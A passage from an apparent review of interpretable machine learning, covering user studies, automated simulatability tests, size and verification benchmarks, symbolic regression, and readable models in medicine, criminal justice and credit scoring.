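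This is some evidence that a readable model can help people sense that something is wrong. But few people mentioned a specific suspicion, and the rearranged charts did not significantly change how ready they thought the model was for use. Across the survey, about two-thirds of people rated the model favourably for deployment. Those with more experience of machine learning read the charts better and were more reluctant to deploy the model, so the reader's experience seems to matter as well as the model's form.

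### Teachers and property workers

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) reports two studies of 168 people each. The participants knew the subject but were not experts in machine learning. People who worked in education used models that predict whether a student will fail the final year of school, and people who worked in property used models that predict whether a house will sell for at least $645,000.

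Each participant worked with one readable model, either a linear model or a decision tree, and one black box that combined many trees. Only some saw a SHAP chart with the black box. Everyone received an overview that ranked the inputs by importance. They then predicted the model's output for one student or house and named the input that mattered most to the model overall.

Bell and colleagues found no significant average difference between readable models and black boxes on either task. People were best at predicting the output of a black box, without SHAP in the education study and with it in the property study. They also found the readable models more confusing. People scored lowest at naming the most important input when they were given decision trees, because they often chose the test at the top of the tree or one at the bottom, despite guidance to the contrary in the overview.

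This seems to conflict with the study by Slack and colleagues, in which people did best with trees. But Slack's participants had to trace every step, and the inputs had no meaning. Bell and colleagues' participants spent only about nine or ten minutes on the whole survey, and a teacher may have a good idea which students will fail without looking at the model. The survey's models were right in 82–89% of cases, so a participant who knew the right answer would usually have matched the model's answer.

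Bell and colleagues conclude instead that people can understand what a system does without knowing how it works, much as they can use a television. Their results don't show which explanation is right. To find out, researchers would have to look at cases where the model is wrong, which are also the cases that matter most for oversight. In those cases, a person who knows the subject and a person who understands the model should give different answers.

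The study has other weaknesses. Each person answered only one question of each kind per model, and some misunderstood the question about the most important input. A nonsignificant result doesn't prove the models were equally easy to understand. Participants who said they were not confused did best at predicting outputs, which suggests the extra information helped some people and hindered others. The researchers did not test whether anyone noticed a wrong prediction or relied on the models appropriately.

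### Language models in place of people

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have replaced the participants with language models. The language model reads an explanation of another system and predicts that system's outputs on new cases. An explanation that improves these predictions gets a high score for simulatability.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that language models can score well on such tests without relying much on the explanation. It studied text classifiers that identify, for example, the profession described in a short biography or the emotion in a comment. The explanations listed influential words, gave reasons in ordinary language, or described concepts inside the classifier. None was a complete readable model, such as an equation or a tree.

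The researchers chose test cases so that the classifier was right in half of them and wrong in the other half. A language model that always gave the correct category would therefore score 50%. On several datasets, a language model given only the task and the category names, with no examples or explanation of the classifier's behaviour, scored above 70%. It must therefore have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

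With three of the four language models, explanations improved the scores only slightly, and with the fourth they did not help. In one comparison, the researchers explained the category "dentist" either by words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry" or by academic words such as "Professor" that counted against it. The average score for the set of medical professions that included dentists was 71.2% with both methods. On film reviews, the language models gave the correct category almost every time, so they predicted almost none of the classifier's mistakes.

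Poché and colleagues propose that the language models mostly solve the original task instead of working out what the classifier will do. The teachers in Bell and colleagues' study may have done the same.

One solution is to replace the category names with labels such as "Class 1", so that the language model has to learn what each label means, but an explanation can then score well just by revealing the hidden name. The researchers showed this by testing an "explanation" that only named the predicted category. It beat every real explanation method, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

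These results don't prove that language models ignore explanations. The explanations helped more when the categories were hard to tell apart, as with anger and annoyance. All four language models had at most 15 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and larger ones might behave differently. The researchers also did not let the models reason before answering.

The researchers recommend using difficult or unfamiliar tasks, comparing several language models, and including more of the classifier's mistakes. As a check, they also recommend adding an uninformative explanation that leaks the category names. An automated test should also report how much the explanation adds to the score a language model gets without it.

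A language model with a calculator could correctly evaluate an equation of 500 symbols, but that would not show whether a person could follow it. Like any other proxy measure, a language model used in place of people needs to be checked against tests on people.

### Which oversight tasks benefit

Making a model small and visible most clearly helps people predict its output. Even this benefit depends on the display and on how much effort people make, since people in the apartment experiments predicted the output less accurately when they saw eight coefficients than when they saw none.

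The evidence does not support the assumption that people who can simulate a model will know when to trust it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested in three experiments whether people relied on such a model more appropriately, and found no improvement. Seeing the model's workings made people worse at noticing large errors in three of their four experiments and made no difference in the other. A cap on model size may therefore help an auditor who has to reproduce a decision, but it does not ensure that a clerk who sees hundreds of decisions a day will stop the bad ones.

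Readable form is more promising when people study a model to find its faults, but the evidence is thinner. It is mainly that the researchers themselves found the flaw in the apartment model, and that users of additive models reported lower confidence when the charts were wrong. None of these studies tested whether people could use a model to contest a decision about themselves.

The only equations participants saw in these experiments were linear, so the results don't show how well people would catch mistakes in the curved formulas that symbolic regression often produces. The fault in the beam equation, for instance, is obvious only to someone who calculates where the curve peaks. A direct test would be to give one group of engineers a formula with a hidden fault of this kind, give a second group only the formula's predictions, and compare how many in each group refuse to use it for large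 forces.

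## Benchmark measurements of size, speed and accuracy

Once a researcher has chosen a proxy for interpretability, a computer can measure thousands of models without human participants. These measurements can show whether different proxies rank models the same way, and how much accuracy a developer loses by keeping a model small.

### Running time and program size

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, measured about 40,000 small models that control simulated machines or play video games. At each moment, such a model takes a list of numbers describing the situation and chooses an action. Developers usually train a neural network to do this by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and learns from rewards.

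The researchers took expert networks that others had already trained and distilled them into simpler models. The simplest way is to train the simple model, or student, on recordings of the expert. But a student that makes one mistake may reach a situation the expert never encountered, so it has no example to follow. A method called DAgger avoids this by letting the student play and training it on what the expert would have done in each situation. On the control tasks and simulated robots, DAgger worked better than training on recordings.

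The students were linear models, decision trees of 4 to 128 nodes, trees whose tests use weighted sums of inputs, and very small neural networks. Kohler and colleagues used the time a computer takes to choose one action as a proxy for per-prediction size, and the length of the program in bytes as a proxy for whole-model size.

Both proxies depend on how the program is written. A software library can compute a whole layer of a network with one short command, which hides the work from a reader. The researchers therefore rewrote every student as plain Python, with each multiplication, addition and comparison written out, and ran the steps one after another. Before this, students of the same type got almost the same measurements even when one had many more parameters than another.

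One of their printed examples is a linear model for a car that has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. From the car's position p and velocity v, it calculates a score for each action:

- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- don't push: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

The model then takes the action with the highest score. If p is −0.5 and the car is moving right at 0.01, the scores are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the model pushes right. If the car is instead moving left at 0.02, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. After working through a few such cases, a reader can see that the model mostly pushes the car in the direction it is already going.

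The two proxies gave different results for trees and networks. Trees were faster because the computer follows only one path through them, but a network could take up fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The measurements therefore support Lipton's claim about compact networks and deep trees only for whole-model size.

Kohler and colleagues say their proxies lead to conclusions similar to those of user studies, but they ran no user study. The ranking by running time matches older experiments in which people found trees easier than equations. The ranking by program size is sometimes the opposite, and they count this as agreement with Lipton, who made an argument rather than reporting an experiment. Almost any result would therefore have agreed with either the experiments or Lipton.

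Their method also has trouble with loops, which are one of the main ways to make a program compact. If the number of repetitions depends on the situation, so does the length of the written-out program. The researchers don't consider this a serious limitation, but it means the method does not yet give a single size for short programs that run for a long time, and the two definitions of interpretability differ most on those programs.

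### Time to verify a network

Another possible proxy is the time software needs to prove something about a model. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, an overseer might ask whether the model would ever push the craft downwards when it is close to the ground. The software searches a range of situations for such a case. If it proves there is none, the overseer knows the model is safe in this respect throughout that range.

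Kohler and colleagues generated 500 random questions of this kind for each task and timed the ones where the software proved that no such case existed. Verification time rose exponentially with the network's size and running time, in line with the theoretical results on how hard networks are to analyse. A size limit can therefore help an overseer verify a model even if nobody reads it.

The researchers tested only small networks, and their random questions may have little to do with real dangers. They note that nobody has worked out how to design questions that cover every risk. They also left out trees, which need different software, so their results don't show whether a tree is quicker to verify than a network of the same size.

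### Scoring programs with language models

A program's size and speed don't show whether a reader can understand it. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) tried to measure this with GPT-4 in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*. One copy of GPT-4 read a program and explained it in ordinary language, without jargon or a line-by-line account. Another copy tried to reconstruct the program from the explanation alone. The score was how closely the best of five reconstructions matched the original program's behaviour.

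The first test compared ten ordinary C programs, for tasks such as sorting and calculating factorials, with programs for the same tasks that had won a contest for unreadable code. GPT-4 reconstructed all ten ordinary programs and none of the contest entries. For listing the proper subsets of a set, meaning every selection that leaves out at least one element, the ordinary program takes 13 printed lines and the contest entry four. A length limit would therefore have favoured the program GPT-4 couldn't reconstruct.

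The second test used 20 programs that a computer had written for playing a strategy game. Bashir and colleagues made the programs harder to read by adding lines that had no effect on how they played:

| Version of the program | Reconstruction chose the same action | Reconstruction got the same match result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.5% | 84.0% |
| With 10 useless lines | 86.6% | 70.5% |
| With 23 useless lines | 73.2% | 49.0% |

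A different program picked at random from the same 20 chose the same action 73.3% of the time. So with 23 useless lines, the explanation was no better than a random guess at which program it described. The score for programs written by people fell less, from 98% to 85%, after the researchers added 71 lines.

Extra length made programs harder to explain when it was clutter, but the shortest programs could be the hardest to explain. Length alone is therefore an unreliable test of whether a model meets the compact-form definition.

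Bashir and colleagues did not compare their scores with human judgements, and they say that user studies should remain the standard. They also point out that a language model may know more about a game than a beginner trying to learn from the program. For a familiar task such as calculating factorials, the explanation may only have to identify the task, since GPT-4 can write the rest from memory. Poché and colleagues found a similar problem when language models predicted a classifier's outputs by solving the original task. Scores would probably also rise with a more capable language model, although the programs would be no easier for people to read.

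### Formulas of 3 to 80 nodes

Researchers in symbolic regression usually measure a formula's size by counting its symbols, which they call nodes. They disagree widely about how many nodes a reader can follow. *Traffic Modelling and Prediction via Symbolic Regression on Road Sensor Data* (2020) describes a formula with 49 nodes, nested 32 levels deep, as "still acceptable for a human stakeholder". The researchers made this judgement themselves. The formula was the largest of 200, most of which had two to six levels.

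*GESR* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its program's output as concise and interpretable, and limits the search to formulas with a maximum length of 80. The formulas it found were much shorter, averaging 13.6 to 31.5 nodes on different groups of problems. But the researchers measured length only on problems where every program in the comparison fitted the data almost perfectly, so harder problems may need longer formulas.

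*GenSR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also presents symbolic regression as a way to find interpretable formulas. It follows the compact-form approach and scores each candidate formula by its accuracy minus a penalty for complexity.

The doctoral thesis *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*, by Guilherme Aldeia, prints formulas that several programs found in scientific data. They show how quickly a formula becomes hard to read (the last row is a constructed example):

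| Nodes | Formula | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.090 + D | Speeds of galaxies at distance D |
| 10 | 1.98 tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78 | Orbital periods of planets at distance a from the Sun |
| 29 | (sin(0.2xe^(−x)) − 0.04)(x + 0.72 sin(5.46x + 0.76) − 0.16) − sin(x + 0.18) | Supernova measurements |
| 79 | w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ | A weighted sum of 20 inputs |

The longest formula here is not the hardest to understand. Anyone can read a weighted sum one term at a time, but few people could say what the supernova formula does as x increases. The sum of two formulas like the supernova one would have 59 nodes, well within a limit of 80. *Improving Model-based Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression of Small Expressions* (2019) describes a search under a strict size limit, but notes that interpretability may require other measures, such as how intuitive the parts of a formula are and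 what its inputs mean.

A limit on nodes also limits the number of inputs. A weighted sum of n inputs has 4n − 1 nodes, so a 20-node limit allows at most five inputs. *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* concludes more generally that, without rules on how formulas combine variables, researchers must either give up symbolic regression for more than a fairly small number of variables or accept very large equations as interpretable.

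Programs often return formulas that are longer than necessary. The widely used AI Feynman benchmark generates data from known physics equations, the longest of which has 40 nodes according to *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026). But *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* (2024) reports a median of 50 nodes for the formulas that Operon, a leading program, found on the Feynman data, and 100 for another program. Unless the two papers count nodes differently, a 40-node cap would have excluded more than half of Operon's formulas but none of the correct equations.

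The difficulty is finding the correct formula. Even if a program were given the shape of the longest equation, it could fill in the operations and variables in about 1.4 × 10³² ways. A size cap shrinks the search space but doesn't ensure that the program finds the correct formula.

### What a size cap costs in accuracy

How much accuracy a developer loses depends largely on the data, especially the number of inputs. In LunarLander, which has eight inputs, Kohler and colleagues found that they could make the controller smaller and faster, up to a point, without lowering its score, and that a small network gave the best balance. In Pong, a table-tennis game with 20 inputs, a tree gave the best balance, and the more complex students failed to solve the game. The researchers suggest that simplicity can help a model perform well in new situations.

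Seaquest, a submarine game, has 180 inputs and 18 possible actions, and none of the students solved it. Across all the tasks, the number of inputs was the best predictor of how large and how slow a good model had to be.

The Seaquest result doesn't rule out a small model that can play the game. The researchers trained only about 400 students on the video games, compared with about 35,000 on the simpler control tasks, and distillation from the game experts worked less well on average. The inputs also describe objects on the screen rather than pixels, so another program has to identify those objects first, and the reported model size doesn't include that program. A small controller for Pong is therefore not evidence that a small model could play from the raw picture.

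Aldeia's thesis compares 25 symbolic regression programs on 12 datasets with no known formula, running each program 30 times. The program with the best average rank for accuracy came 20th for size, and the runner-up came 24th. Only one program was in the top ten for both. This suggests a trade-off between accuracy and size, though comparing different programs can't show how a tighter size limit would affect any one of them.

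Li, Zhang and colleagues ran GESR with and without the language models that guide its search, which allows a closer comparison. In 12 of 13 groups of problems, the guided search found formulas that were both shorter and more accurate. In the remaining group, where the problems have no known formula, the unguided search had a higher R² (0.952 against 0.936) but longer formulas (an average of 41.6 nodes against 23.7). A better search can therefore find formulas that are both shorter and more accurate when a short formula generated the data, but extra length is more likely to be useful when there may be no such formula. The evidence for this is weak because the lengths come only from the easier problems.

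A developer can also simplify a formula during the search. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* describes a method that replaces part of a formula with a simpler part that gives nearly the same values on the data. In tests on six datasets, the method lowered the prediction error by about 20% in a typical run. The formulas were about as long on average as those found without it, but used fewer complicated operations. On one dataset, the smallest formula had 9 nodes with the method and 15 without it, and the 9-node formula was slightly more accurate.

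But some of these replacements are correct only for the data the program has seen. In one case, it replaced "the larger of x₅² and x₀" with x₅², because x₅² had always been larger. If x₀ is ever larger, the two formulas will give different answers. Someone who reads only the short formula won't know that the program removed a condition, and in a safety system that condition might have been there for a reason.

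A short formula can also fit the data almost perfectly and still be wrong. Aldeia tested the programs on another 12 datasets, most of them from physics and astronomy. The known equations usually have fewer than 20 nodes, so a tight size limit would not have excluded them. For seven of the datasets, the thesis gives a formula of at most 29 nodes with an R² that rounds to 1. But one program recovered a single known law, and the others recovered none.

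The 10-node formula for orbital periods fits the six planets that Kepler knew, but the function tanh levels off at 1, so the predicted period can never exceed 1.98 + 0.78 = 2.76 in standardised units, or roughly 40 years. Uranus takes 84 years to orbit the Sun. The formula would pass almost any size cap, and its accuracy score would not have revealed the error, but an astronomer could reject it on sight because periods keep rising with distance.

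### When a simple model is likely to exist

Small models lose some accuracy because of how developers train them, as Ghose and Ravindran showed in the two papers that discuss the limits on tree depth. Developers normally train a model on the same mix of cases it will be used on. Ghose and Ravindran instead searched for the training mix that produced the most accurate model of a given size. That mix might include more or fewer difficult cases than the normal one. They then tested the models on the normal mix.

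The tests measured accuracy by the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the cases it is meant to detect and raises few false alarms. The scores of small models improved in most of the tests and more than doubled in some. The gains tended to disappear as the models grew. A benchmark of small models trained in the standard way may therefore exaggerate how much a size cap reduces accuracy.

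*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2022) suggests a way for developers to judge whether searching for a simple model is worth the effort. The paper defines the Rashomon set as all the models of a certain type that are almost as accurate as the best one. A large Rashomon set is more likely to include a simple model than a small one.

The set of models that fit the data about equally well is difficult to measure directly, but when it is large, very different methods of machine learning tend to reach similar accuracy. It is easier for a developer to run several methods and compare their accuracy. If the results are similar, it is reasonable to look for a simple model. For example, a lender whose linear model, tree and neural network predict defaults equally well has little reason to use the network.

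The check is not a proof, and it does not specify how small a model must be to count as simple. A tree may be simple compared with the other models in the set and still be too large for a loan officer to follow.

Whether a small, accurate model exists also depends on the model's form. In Cooper and colleagues' tests on tic-tac-toe positions, a tree limited to depth 3 was much less accurate than one limited to depth 6. Yet the rule for winning fits in one sentence: a player needs three in a row. A tree can't express "in a row", so it has to check the squares of each of the eight possible lines one at a time. The depth limit lowers accuracy here because the developer chose a tree. A short program, which is also readable, could loop over the eight lines and make no mistakes.

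## Small models used in medicine, credit and criminal justice

Developers have built readable models for real decisions about patients, defendants and borrowers. A few are well known because someone read them and learned something important. Researchers pick these cases because reading the model worked, and nobody counts the models that people read without noticing a fault. The cases show what people can learn by reading a model, but we can't estimate from them how often this happens.

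### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, researchers tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.

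Another program in the project produced rules, one of which assigned pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death than other patients. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that lowered these patients' risk.

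Testing on other patients in the same data could not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care and a model scored better if it rated their risk as low. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says such a model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. Insurers want to know what happens to patients under normal care, while doctors are deciding what that care will be.

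The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care and so appeared to be at low risk. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could fix it by changing one weight.

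Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, which describes 14,199 patients by 46 inputs. They trained a generalised additive model with a term for each input, and added ten terms for pairs of inputs, which a reader can view as heat maps. Each term adds to or subtracts from a risk score, which the model converts into a probability:

risk of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

An average patient has a score of about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which raises that patient's risk to 23% or more. The model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression on the same data.

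The fault was again easy to see, because the graph for asthma showed a negative score. A doctor could delete that term or redraw it with a positive score, but would have to choose the new value using medical judgement. The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but they had not confirmed it.

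The graph for heart rate revealed that the data listed a rate of zero for 91% of patients, apparently because staff had treated any rate from 40 to 120 as normal and not entered it. The model's curve over that range was therefore not based on any data.

The 1990s rules had missed some of these patterns. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports that the program had learned no rules about chest pain or heart disease. The researchers had used a small model to guess what was wrong with a larger one, and it revealed only some of the problems.

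The additive model is decomposable because a doctor can state what each of its 56 terms means. It is too large to simulate in practice. To reproduce one prediction, a person would have to read a value from each of 56 plots and add them up, and nobody could keep all the plots in mind. It therefore fails the size-threshold definition under any strict limit. It comes closer to meeting the compact-form definition, though calling 56 plots "succinct" is generous. Its form helped people find faults without simulating the model.

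They did need medical knowledge to recognise that the asthma graph was wrong. The model's predicted risk also jumps at ages 67 and 86, and reading the graph doesn't show why. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may explain the jump at 67, and that the one at 86 may reflect either how doctors treat very old patients or an error in the model. These are reasonable guesses, but the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study also found reasons to accept a jump at age 38 that the researchers had planted.

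The same paper describes a much larger additive model, with 4,456 terms, that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Caruana and colleagues showed only the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients. For one patient, all six were drugs, mainly for cancer, and a doctor could infer that the cancer was not responding well to treatment.

The six terms added 1.54 to that patient's score. The patient's predicted risk was 93%, against an average of 9%, a difference of about 4.9 points on the score's log-odds scale. The six terms therefore explain roughly a third of the difference, and thousands of other terms account for the rest. Sorting terms by size makes a decision easier to trace, but a short list of the largest ones can leave out most of the calculation.

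### A seizure score that doctors can add up

Some seriously ill patients have seizures with no outward signs. Doctors can detect them with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, but continuous monitoring is expensive. The 2HELPS2B score estimates a patient's risk of seizures from five EEG findings and one fact from the patient's history:

| Finding | Points |
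|---|---|
| Brief rhythmic bursts that may be part of a seizure | 2 |
| Repeating discharges or rhythmic slow waves on one side of the brain, or independent repeating discharges on both sides | 1 |
| Occasional spikes or sharp waves typical of epilepsy | 1 |
| A repeating or rhythmic pattern faster than two per second (with one exception) | 1 |
| Extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of certain patterns | 1 |
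| A past seizure, or a recent event that looked like one | 1 |

If a patient with bleeding in the brain has had a twitching arm and the first hour of EEG shows repeating discharges on one side, each finding scores one point. A total of 2 means a 27% risk, and the recommendation is at least 24 hours of monitoring. Without the twitching, the score would be 1, the risk 12% and the recommended time 12 hours. A doctor who doubts that the twitching was a seizure can immediately see how much it changes the risk and the recommended monitoring time.

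The published risks also fit a short equation, 1 / (1 + e^(3 − score)), in which every point multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7.

In *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients* (2017), Struck, Ustun and colleagues developed a seizure risk score from 5,427 EEG recordings. They used a program that searches for the best logistic regression with at most six inputs and whole-number weights from −10 to 10. Without these limits, they obtained a model with 21 inputs and an AUC of 0.837, compared with 0.819 for the score. The limits lowered the AUC by 0.018 but allowed doctors to do the calculation by hand.

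The search method also mattered. A more standard method under the same limits produced a model with almost the same AUC, 0.821, but a calibration error of 8.9%, against 2.7% for 2HELPS2B. Calibration error measures the typical gap between the predicted risk and the share of patients who have seizures. Doctors need that gap to be small if they are to act on the predicted risks.

Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, then tested the score on 2,111 new patients at six centres:

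| Score | Predicted risk | Patients who had seizures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Under 5% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 88% | 93% |

The calibration error was 4.0%, which met the researchers' target of less than 5%, and the AUC was 0.804. The score slightly underestimated the risk at every level from 1 upwards. The study included only patients whose doctors had ordered an EEG of at least 12 hours and excluded those who had had a cardiac arrest, so the results may not apply to all hospital patients.

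More recent studies have tried the score in other settings. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to routine recordings at a hospital in Taiwan, most lasting 20 to 30 minutes. A seizure followed within 24 hours in 12% of cases with a score of 1, and in all five cases with a score of 4 or more. The 12% figure matches the original prediction, but Hsiao and colleagues looked for convulsive seizures, while the original studies counted seizures on the EEG.

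Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*, studied what happened when three Texas hospitals added the score to their EEG reports. Among patients with scores of 0 to 2, the average monitoring time fell by 22.5%. Staff still monitored patients for much longer than recommended for their scores, with an average of 16.4 hours instead of one for those who scored 0. Many of the longest recordings were of patients with brain damage after cardiac arrest, and Valaparla and colleagues think doctors may have wanted the EEG to judge the chances of recovery, not to look for seizures. This was a small before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospitals could explain some of the reduction.

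None of the 101 patients with low scores had a seizure during monitoring. This is reassuring but odd, because 85 of them had scored 1 or 2, and at the published risks about 16 patients would have had seizures. Either the published risks are too high for these hospitals, or staff scored patients differently. The hospitals also called a score of 2 low risk, while the 2020 study classed it as high risk. Readers can find this disagreement by comparing the two papers because the score and its risks are public.

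A simple score is also easy to reuse for another purpose. Roosemberg, Bolaños and colleagues (2026), in *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness*, examined 33 patients who had remained unresponsive after sedation. Four of the nine with scores of at least 2 showed no improvement, compared with one of the other 24. The researchers warn that these results don't establish that the score can predict recovery.

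2HELPS2B meets both definitions of interpretability. A ward doctor can trace its result, predict how a new finding would change it, and challenge any of the points. But most of the points depend on a specialist's reading of the EEG. The ward doctor can check the addition, but not whether the specialist identified the patterns correctly.

### Three rules and a secret score

COMPAS is a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker does not publish the model. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica argued that its scores were racially biased, but people outside the company couldn't find out why it gave any particular prediction. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, asked whether a secret model was necessary. They applied their program, CORELS, to ProPublica's data from Broward County, Florida,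 and it produced this list for predicting whether a person will reoffend within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18–20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

CORELS looks for the rule list with the lowest total of errors and a penalty for each rule. There are too many possible lists to try them all, so for each unfinished list, the program calculates the lowest total that any longer version could reach. If that is higher than the lowest total found so far, it discards that list and every extension of it. When the search ends, the program has proved that no other list made from the same candidate rules has a lower total on the training data. The proof doesn't show that the rules are fair or would work in another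 county.

On cases outside the training data, CORELS was right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. The difference is too small to show that the rules are better. Angelino and colleagues also found that random forests, which combine many trees, were no more accurate than their rule lists. Under Semenova and colleagues' check, this result suggests that a small model was worth looking for.

The result suggests that COMPAS's secrecy gained nothing in accuracy here, but CORELS and COMPAS are both wrong about one person in three, so it doesn't show that either is good enough to decide who goes free. Accuracy also gives the same weight to detaining someone who would not have reoffended as to releasing someone who does. Angelino and colleagues acknowledge that their lists don't account for the harm done by errors or identify causes, and conclude that people can't use them to make policy. The comparison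 may also favour CORELS, because the researchers trained and tested it on data from the same county. COMPAS produces a graded score, and converting it to a yes or no loses information.

The list meets both definitions, and a judge or defence lawyer could apply it in seconds. Reading it also shows that, strangely, it predicts that a 22-year-old woman with three prior offences will reoffend but a 20-year-old woman with the same record will not. It predicts that a 20-year-old man will reoffend even if he has no record. A lawyer could use these examples to contest a decision, but couldn't find them from the accuracy figure.

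Reading the rules isn't enough to tell whether the list is racially biased. Race is not an input, but the number of prior offences on someone's record may depend partly on how heavily the police patrol their neighbourhood. To find out whether the list makes more mistakes about one group than another, someone has to compare its predictions with what happened to people in each group. The same test works on a secret model if its predictions are available, which is how ProPublica examined COMPAS.

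### Credit scores that applicants can't read

A model's maker may be able to read it even when the people it scores cannot. Lipton reports that FICO, whose scores many American lenders use, trains its credit models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason. The inputs include a borrower's debt ratio, number of late payments and average age of accounts. FICO divides each input into ranges and gives each range its own weight.

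Suppose a lender gives no points for a debt ratio above 50% and 20 points for a ratio between 30% and 50%. An applicant owes €3,000 and has a credit limit of €5,000, so the ratio is 60%. Paying off €400 lowers it to 52% and adds no points, while paying off €600 lowers it to 48% and adds 20. Someone at the company can see this from the scorecard, but an applicant without it cannot tell that paying off another €200 would have added 20 points.

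A credit scorecard has a readable form, so it meets the compact-form definition if it is short. It meets the size-threshold definition only if it contains few enough ranges. Either way, an analyst can trace a decision by adding up the points. An applicant can't do this, however small the model is. Even if the law entitles them to an explanation, a list of reasons would not let them check the total.

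Lenders have a reason to keep the scorecard private. The same applicant could ask the bank to raise the credit limit to €7,500, which would cut the ratio to 40% and earn the 20 points without making the loan safer. Lipton notes that FICO and the credit bureau Experian acknowledge that people can manipulate their scores, and suggest guides to improving them. If enough borrowers do this, the scores may stop predicting who will repay.

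Keeping the weights secret is only a partial defence, since general advice is enough for this kind of manipulation. It also disadvantages honest applicants. Someone who finds a late payment recorded by mistake can ask for a correction, but without the weights they can't work out whether the mistake caused the refusal.

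## Programs and equations extracted from neural networks

Developers built the medical, court and credit models to be readable from the start. The most capable AI systems are large neural networks whose weights nobody can read. Such a network could meet the compact-form definition only if someone turned all or part of it into a short tree, program or diagram.

Developers can replace a network with a program or equation extracted from it, and then only the replacement has to work and be safe. If they instead keep running the network and use the extracted program or equation to explain it, the explanation has to match what the network does.

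### Game-playing trees that software can verify

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) replaces the network with a decision tree. Its method, VIPER, trains the tree to imitate a network that already plays a game well. VIPER extends the DAgger method by also using the network's estimate of the score that each action will lead to. A mistake hardly matters if the best action leads to 20 points and the worst to 19, but it matters a lot if the worst leads to 5. VIPER shows the tree more of the situations where the gap between the best and worst actions is large, so the tree learns to avoid the most serious mistakes.

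This made the trees much smaller. For a perfect score on the Atari game Pong, DAgger needed a tree of 7,967 nodes and VIPER needed 769. Bastani and colleagues then used verification software, called solvers, to check what the trees would do:

| Task | Nodes | Tests | Score | What the researchers proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 1 | Perfect | The pole stays up for the first ten steps, using simplified physics |
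| Simplified Pong | 31 | 15 | Perfect | The tree never loses, after a repair |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 384 | Perfect | In five situations, how far the inputs can shift without changing the move |
| Simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,878 | 4,014 (network: 4,189) | Nothing |

In the simplified Pong, a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle. The researchers used the solver to search for a starting position in the upper half of the screen from which the tree would lose. A proof covering 40 steps is enough for a game of any length, because within that time a ball that the paddle hits returns to the upper half, where the same argument applies again.

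The tree had played perfectly in tests, but the solver found a way for it to lose. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The researchers studied this case, found a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and added a test at the top of the tree to override it. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

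The researchers could repair the tree without understanding all of it because it was readable and the solver identified which parts to examine. The tree's size mainly affected the solver's speed. Kohler and colleagues later found a similar link between size and verification time in small networks.

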